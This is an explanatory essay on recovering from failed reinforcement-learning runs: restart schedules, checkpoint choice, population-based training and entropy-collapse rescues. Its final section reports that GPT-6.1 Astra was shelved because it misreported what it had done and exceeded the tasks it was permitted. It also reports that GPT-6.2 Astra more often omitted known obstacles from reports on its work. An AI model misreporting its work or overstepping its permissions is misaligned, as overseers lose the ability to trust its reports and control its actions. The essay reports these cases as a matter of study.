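Changing the settings may not be enough either. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes six versions of a 14-billion-parameter coding agent. The first collapsed in about 30 steps, with entropy falling from 0.42 to 0.03 and answers shrinking to about four tokens. Later versions changed the update rule, the rewards and the learning rate. The sixth remained stable up to step 146 but didn't learn, and Verma concludes that the tasks were too hard for a model of that size. Training a larger model on the same tasks would test this.

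### When run times have a heavy tail

Restarts can also save time when every run would succeed eventually. Consider a program that takes one minute half the time and 1,000 minutes otherwise, so that it averages about 500 minutes. Stopping it after one minute and trying again reduces the average to two minutes. In general, if a run takes a random time $T$ and we restart it whenever it reaches a cut-off $c$, the expected total time is

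$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(T, c)]}{P(T \le c)}.$$

This is the average time spent on one attempt, divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds.

Restarting helps most when run times have a heavy tail, meaning that extremely long runs are common enough to dominate the average. Suppose the chance that a run lasts longer than $t$ minutes is $1/t$, for any $t$ above 1. A run that has lasted 10 minutes then has a 50% chance of lasting at least another 10, and one that has lasted 100 has a 50% chance of lasting at least another 100, so the expected wait grows as the run goes on. Without restarts the average time to finish is infinite, but restarting every run that reaches about 3.1 minutes reduces the average total time, including the abandoned runs, to about 3.1 minutes.

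With the plain policy gradient, very large steps can cause enormous waits. These waits follow a similar pattern, and restarting is a good way to escape them. Restarting doesn't help if the chance of success is the same at every step, because a fresh run is then no closer to success than the old one. In practice it is further from success, since it has to repeat the early training.

Choosing the best cut-off requires knowing how run times vary. As *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) recounts, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that a single fixed cut-off is optimal if the distribution is known, and found a schedule of cut-offs to use if it isn't:

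$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$$

The schedule grows by repeating everything so far and then adding an attempt twice as long as the longest one. The first 15 attempts include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets eight units of time in total. Whatever the best cut-off is, the schedule therefore spends a reasonable share of its time on attempts of about that length. If $\ell$ is the best expected time for someone who knows the distribution, the schedule's expected time is at most proportional to $\ell \log \ell$, according to *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023).

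The same paper points out that this schedule can be slower than never restarting. A program that always takes eight units would finish after 32, because the fifteenth attempt is the first that is long enough. A variant in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), which begins 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8, would finish after 20.

Restarting may help much less in practice than in the heavy-tailed example. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) studied a program that solves logic problems. Restarting at the best time, estimated from recorded runs, would have made the program 1.39 times as fast on average. In practice, restarts made it 1.06 times as fast.

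To apply Luby's schedule to training, developers would need to set its unit of time to the length of the shortest run that could plausibly succeed, since shorter attempts would be wasted. They would also need to choose a target score in advance, because a training run doesn't end with a correct answer the way a logic solver's run does.

### A fresh start, a checkpoint or several runs

Take a run of 1,000 steps that has ended badly, with a checkpoint saved at step 600.

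| Choice | Training steps | What it keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 1,000 more | None of the learned weights | The same failure again, if the setup caused it |
| Return to the checkpoint | 400 more | Weights and optimiser state from step 600 | The fault was already there at step 600 |
| Five runs side by side from the outset | 5,000 in total, in the time of 1,000 | All five results | Four unnecessary runs, or no reliable way to pick the best |

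Let $L$ be the length of a full run and $c$ the step at which someone saved the checkpoint. If fresh runs succeed with probability $p$ and continuations from the checkpoint with probability $q$, the expected number of steps until the first success is $L/p$ for fresh runs and $(L-c)/q$ for continuations. Going back is therefore cheaper when

$$\frac{q}{p} > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With a checkpoint at step 600, continuations need to succeed only 40% as often as fresh runs. If 70% of fresh runs succeed, 28% of continuations must succeed. This assumes that no attempt can be judged until it ends. An early sign of failure would reduce the training needed for both options.

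Going back to a late checkpoint saves the most computation, but that checkpoint is the most likely to contain the fault. Starting again removes anything the old weights might retain, including the warm-start damage described earlier.

### Population-based training

Population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines parallel runs with copying. A typical version works like this:

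1. Train 20 networks side by side, with different random weights and different settings, such as the learning rate.
2. Score them all at regular intervals.
3. Replace each of the four worst with a copy of one of the four best, including its settings.
4. Change the copied settings slightly, for instance by raising or lowering the learning rate by 20%, and continue training.

The method can find settings that change during training, which a search over fixed settings can't do, and it takes about as long as a single run if there are enough machines.

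Copying the leaders can also make the population converge too early. If the copies stay near the top, the four networks that led at the first comparison replace the other 16 within four rounds. A setting that scores 60 early on and levels off at 65 will then eliminate one that scores 50 early on but would have reached 80. This is likely to happen with a lower learning rate, which often improves the score at once by making updates less noisy, even when a higher rate would give a better result later.

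Changing the copied settings restores little of the lost variety, because the copies still share the leader's weights. Frankle and colleagues' branching experiments suggest that such copies will often stay in the same low-error region. If they do, 20 related networks protect much less against a shared fault than 20 independent ones would.

The remedies for genetic algorithms apply here too. Developers can slow the spread of good settings by waiting longer between comparisons, allowing copying only within separate groups, or keeping some runs that never copy.

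### Going back after an entropy collapse

*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a return to a checkpoint with a change of settings. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per attempt. During training, policy entropy fell sharply while the reward stopped improving.

Their program watches for this pattern. Let $\bar H_u$ be the average entropy over the last $w$ steps at step $u$, and $\bar a_u$ the average score that a judging model gave the answers. The program detects a collapse when

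$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad \text{and} \quad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

for several checks in a row. Here $\delta_H$ is the smallest fall in entropy that counts, and $\delta_a$ is the largest change in score that still counts as flat. Like Wang's collapse warning rule, the test doesn't rely on falling entropy alone.

The program then restores the weights and the optimiser's state from the last checkpoint before the collapse. It raises the strength of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowers the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. In the main run, training went back to step 20 and continued to step 25.

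Going back took less time than starting again. Generating the attempts for five steps took about two hours, while getting to step 20 from the beginning had taken about seven and a half. Neither figure includes the time spent updating the weights.

After the return, entropy eventually recovered, the model moved away from its reference model more slowly, and its validation score was higher than in the original continuation. At step 25, it scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a test of visual web research, when allowed 75 search rounds, and 35.7% when allowed 50. The comparison between the two continuations is therefore fair only if both had the same limit. The size of the gain is also unclear, because Tai and colleagues plot the original continuation's score without stating its value.

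Tai and colleagues did not test the same settings from the start of training. They give two reasons for waiting: early training already explores a lot, so a stronger bonus could stop the model from building on its first successes, and the right amount of exploration changes during training. Both reasons are plausible, and Jia and colleagues' early entropy bonuses brought no lasting gain, though on different tasks.

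The evidence also comes from a single rescue that changed three things at once. Continuing from step 20 with the old settings would show whether a new set of random attempts was enough to avoid the collapse. Applying the new settings to the collapsed policy would show whether going back was necessary. Without that second test, Tai and colleagues have little support for their claim that the collapsed policy could no longer reach the strategies the rescued one found.

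### Too much exploration

A stronger entropy bonus can do damage of its own. Verma logged five versions of a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by looking things up in Wikipedia. Each version controlled entropy differently from the start:

| Version | Control | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| 2 | Large entropy bonus | Rose until the output was incoherent |
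| 3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Did not stabilise |
| 4 | Higher upper clipping limit | Fell, but later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov | Swung up and down, then drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750 |

For each token, Clip-Cov multiplies the difference between its probability and the average by the difference between its advantage and the average. A large product usually means that training is reinforcing a choice the model already favours. Clip-Cov excludes a small fraction of these tokens from the update, about 2 in 10,000 in this run.

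Verma concludes that a bonus applied to all tokens has no stable setting, but tested only two strengths on one task, which is too few to establish that. The book also describes version 3 inconsistently, once as a slower explosion and once as a return of the collapse. The logs record only some points on each curve, and Verma interpolated the rest. The runs still show that a bonus can overshoot badly. Five steps after a rescue, as in Long-MDR, may be too soon to tell whether the bonus will overshoot.

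### Choosing the checkpoint

A checkpoint is useful only if it was saved before the step that decided the outcome, and developers often can't identify that step until the run has failed. If someone training Wang's household agent had noticed the failure only when success reached zero, going back 30 steps would have meant restarting from a model already in decline. When a model has learned a misleading shortcut, developers may see no warning, since its ordinary scores can look fine.

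Storage limits how far back developers can go. Verma reports that saving a checkpoint lengthened a training step from 735 seconds to 965, and recommends keeping only two checkpoints. With a save every 50 steps, two checkpoints reach back at most 100 steps, less than half the length of the decline in the first search agent. A better compromise is to keep checkpoints of roughly doubling age, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 saves old. Five checkpoints then cover 16 saves, and developers never have to go back much more than twice as far as necessary.

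Researchers can find a usable checkpoint by briefly resuming training from several with the corrected settings. If every checkpoint before the decisive step recovers and none after it does, they can search 16 checkpoints in about four tests by halving the range each time. But if a usable checkpoint recovers only 80% of the time, a single run will wrongly reject it one time in five. Doing three runs per checkpoint and taking the majority result roughly halves that risk, but raises the total to about 12 short runs.

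The tests must also be large enough to compare checkpoints. Verma's fifth search agent scored 66.7% at step 750 on about 36 trivia questions, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Two later tests of the same agent on 500 questions gave 44.0% and 55.6%. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score on a small test tends to select a lucky one. The two later scores differ by too much for sampling error alone to explain, so the testing method probably changed as well.

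### Why OpenAI kept the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

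Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate what caused the problems and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* says only that OpenAI "hopes to reuse" the base model. Both articles draw on the same Wall Street Journal report, so they don't independently confirm the plan.

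OpenAI's plan would be a return to a checkpoint on a very large scale, keeping the expensive pretraining and repeating the later training that shapes how the model behaves. This makes sense if the faults arose during that later training. If the base model already had a strong tendency towards them, new rewards would have to overcome it each time. OpenAI had not yet identified the cause when it announced its decision.

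GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't say whether it has the same base model, so its release is not evidence that going back worked. The problem with honest reporting also remained. OpenAI's safety assessment, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Training the same base model once with the old rewards and once with the new, then comparing how often each version misreports its work, would help show where the fault comes from.
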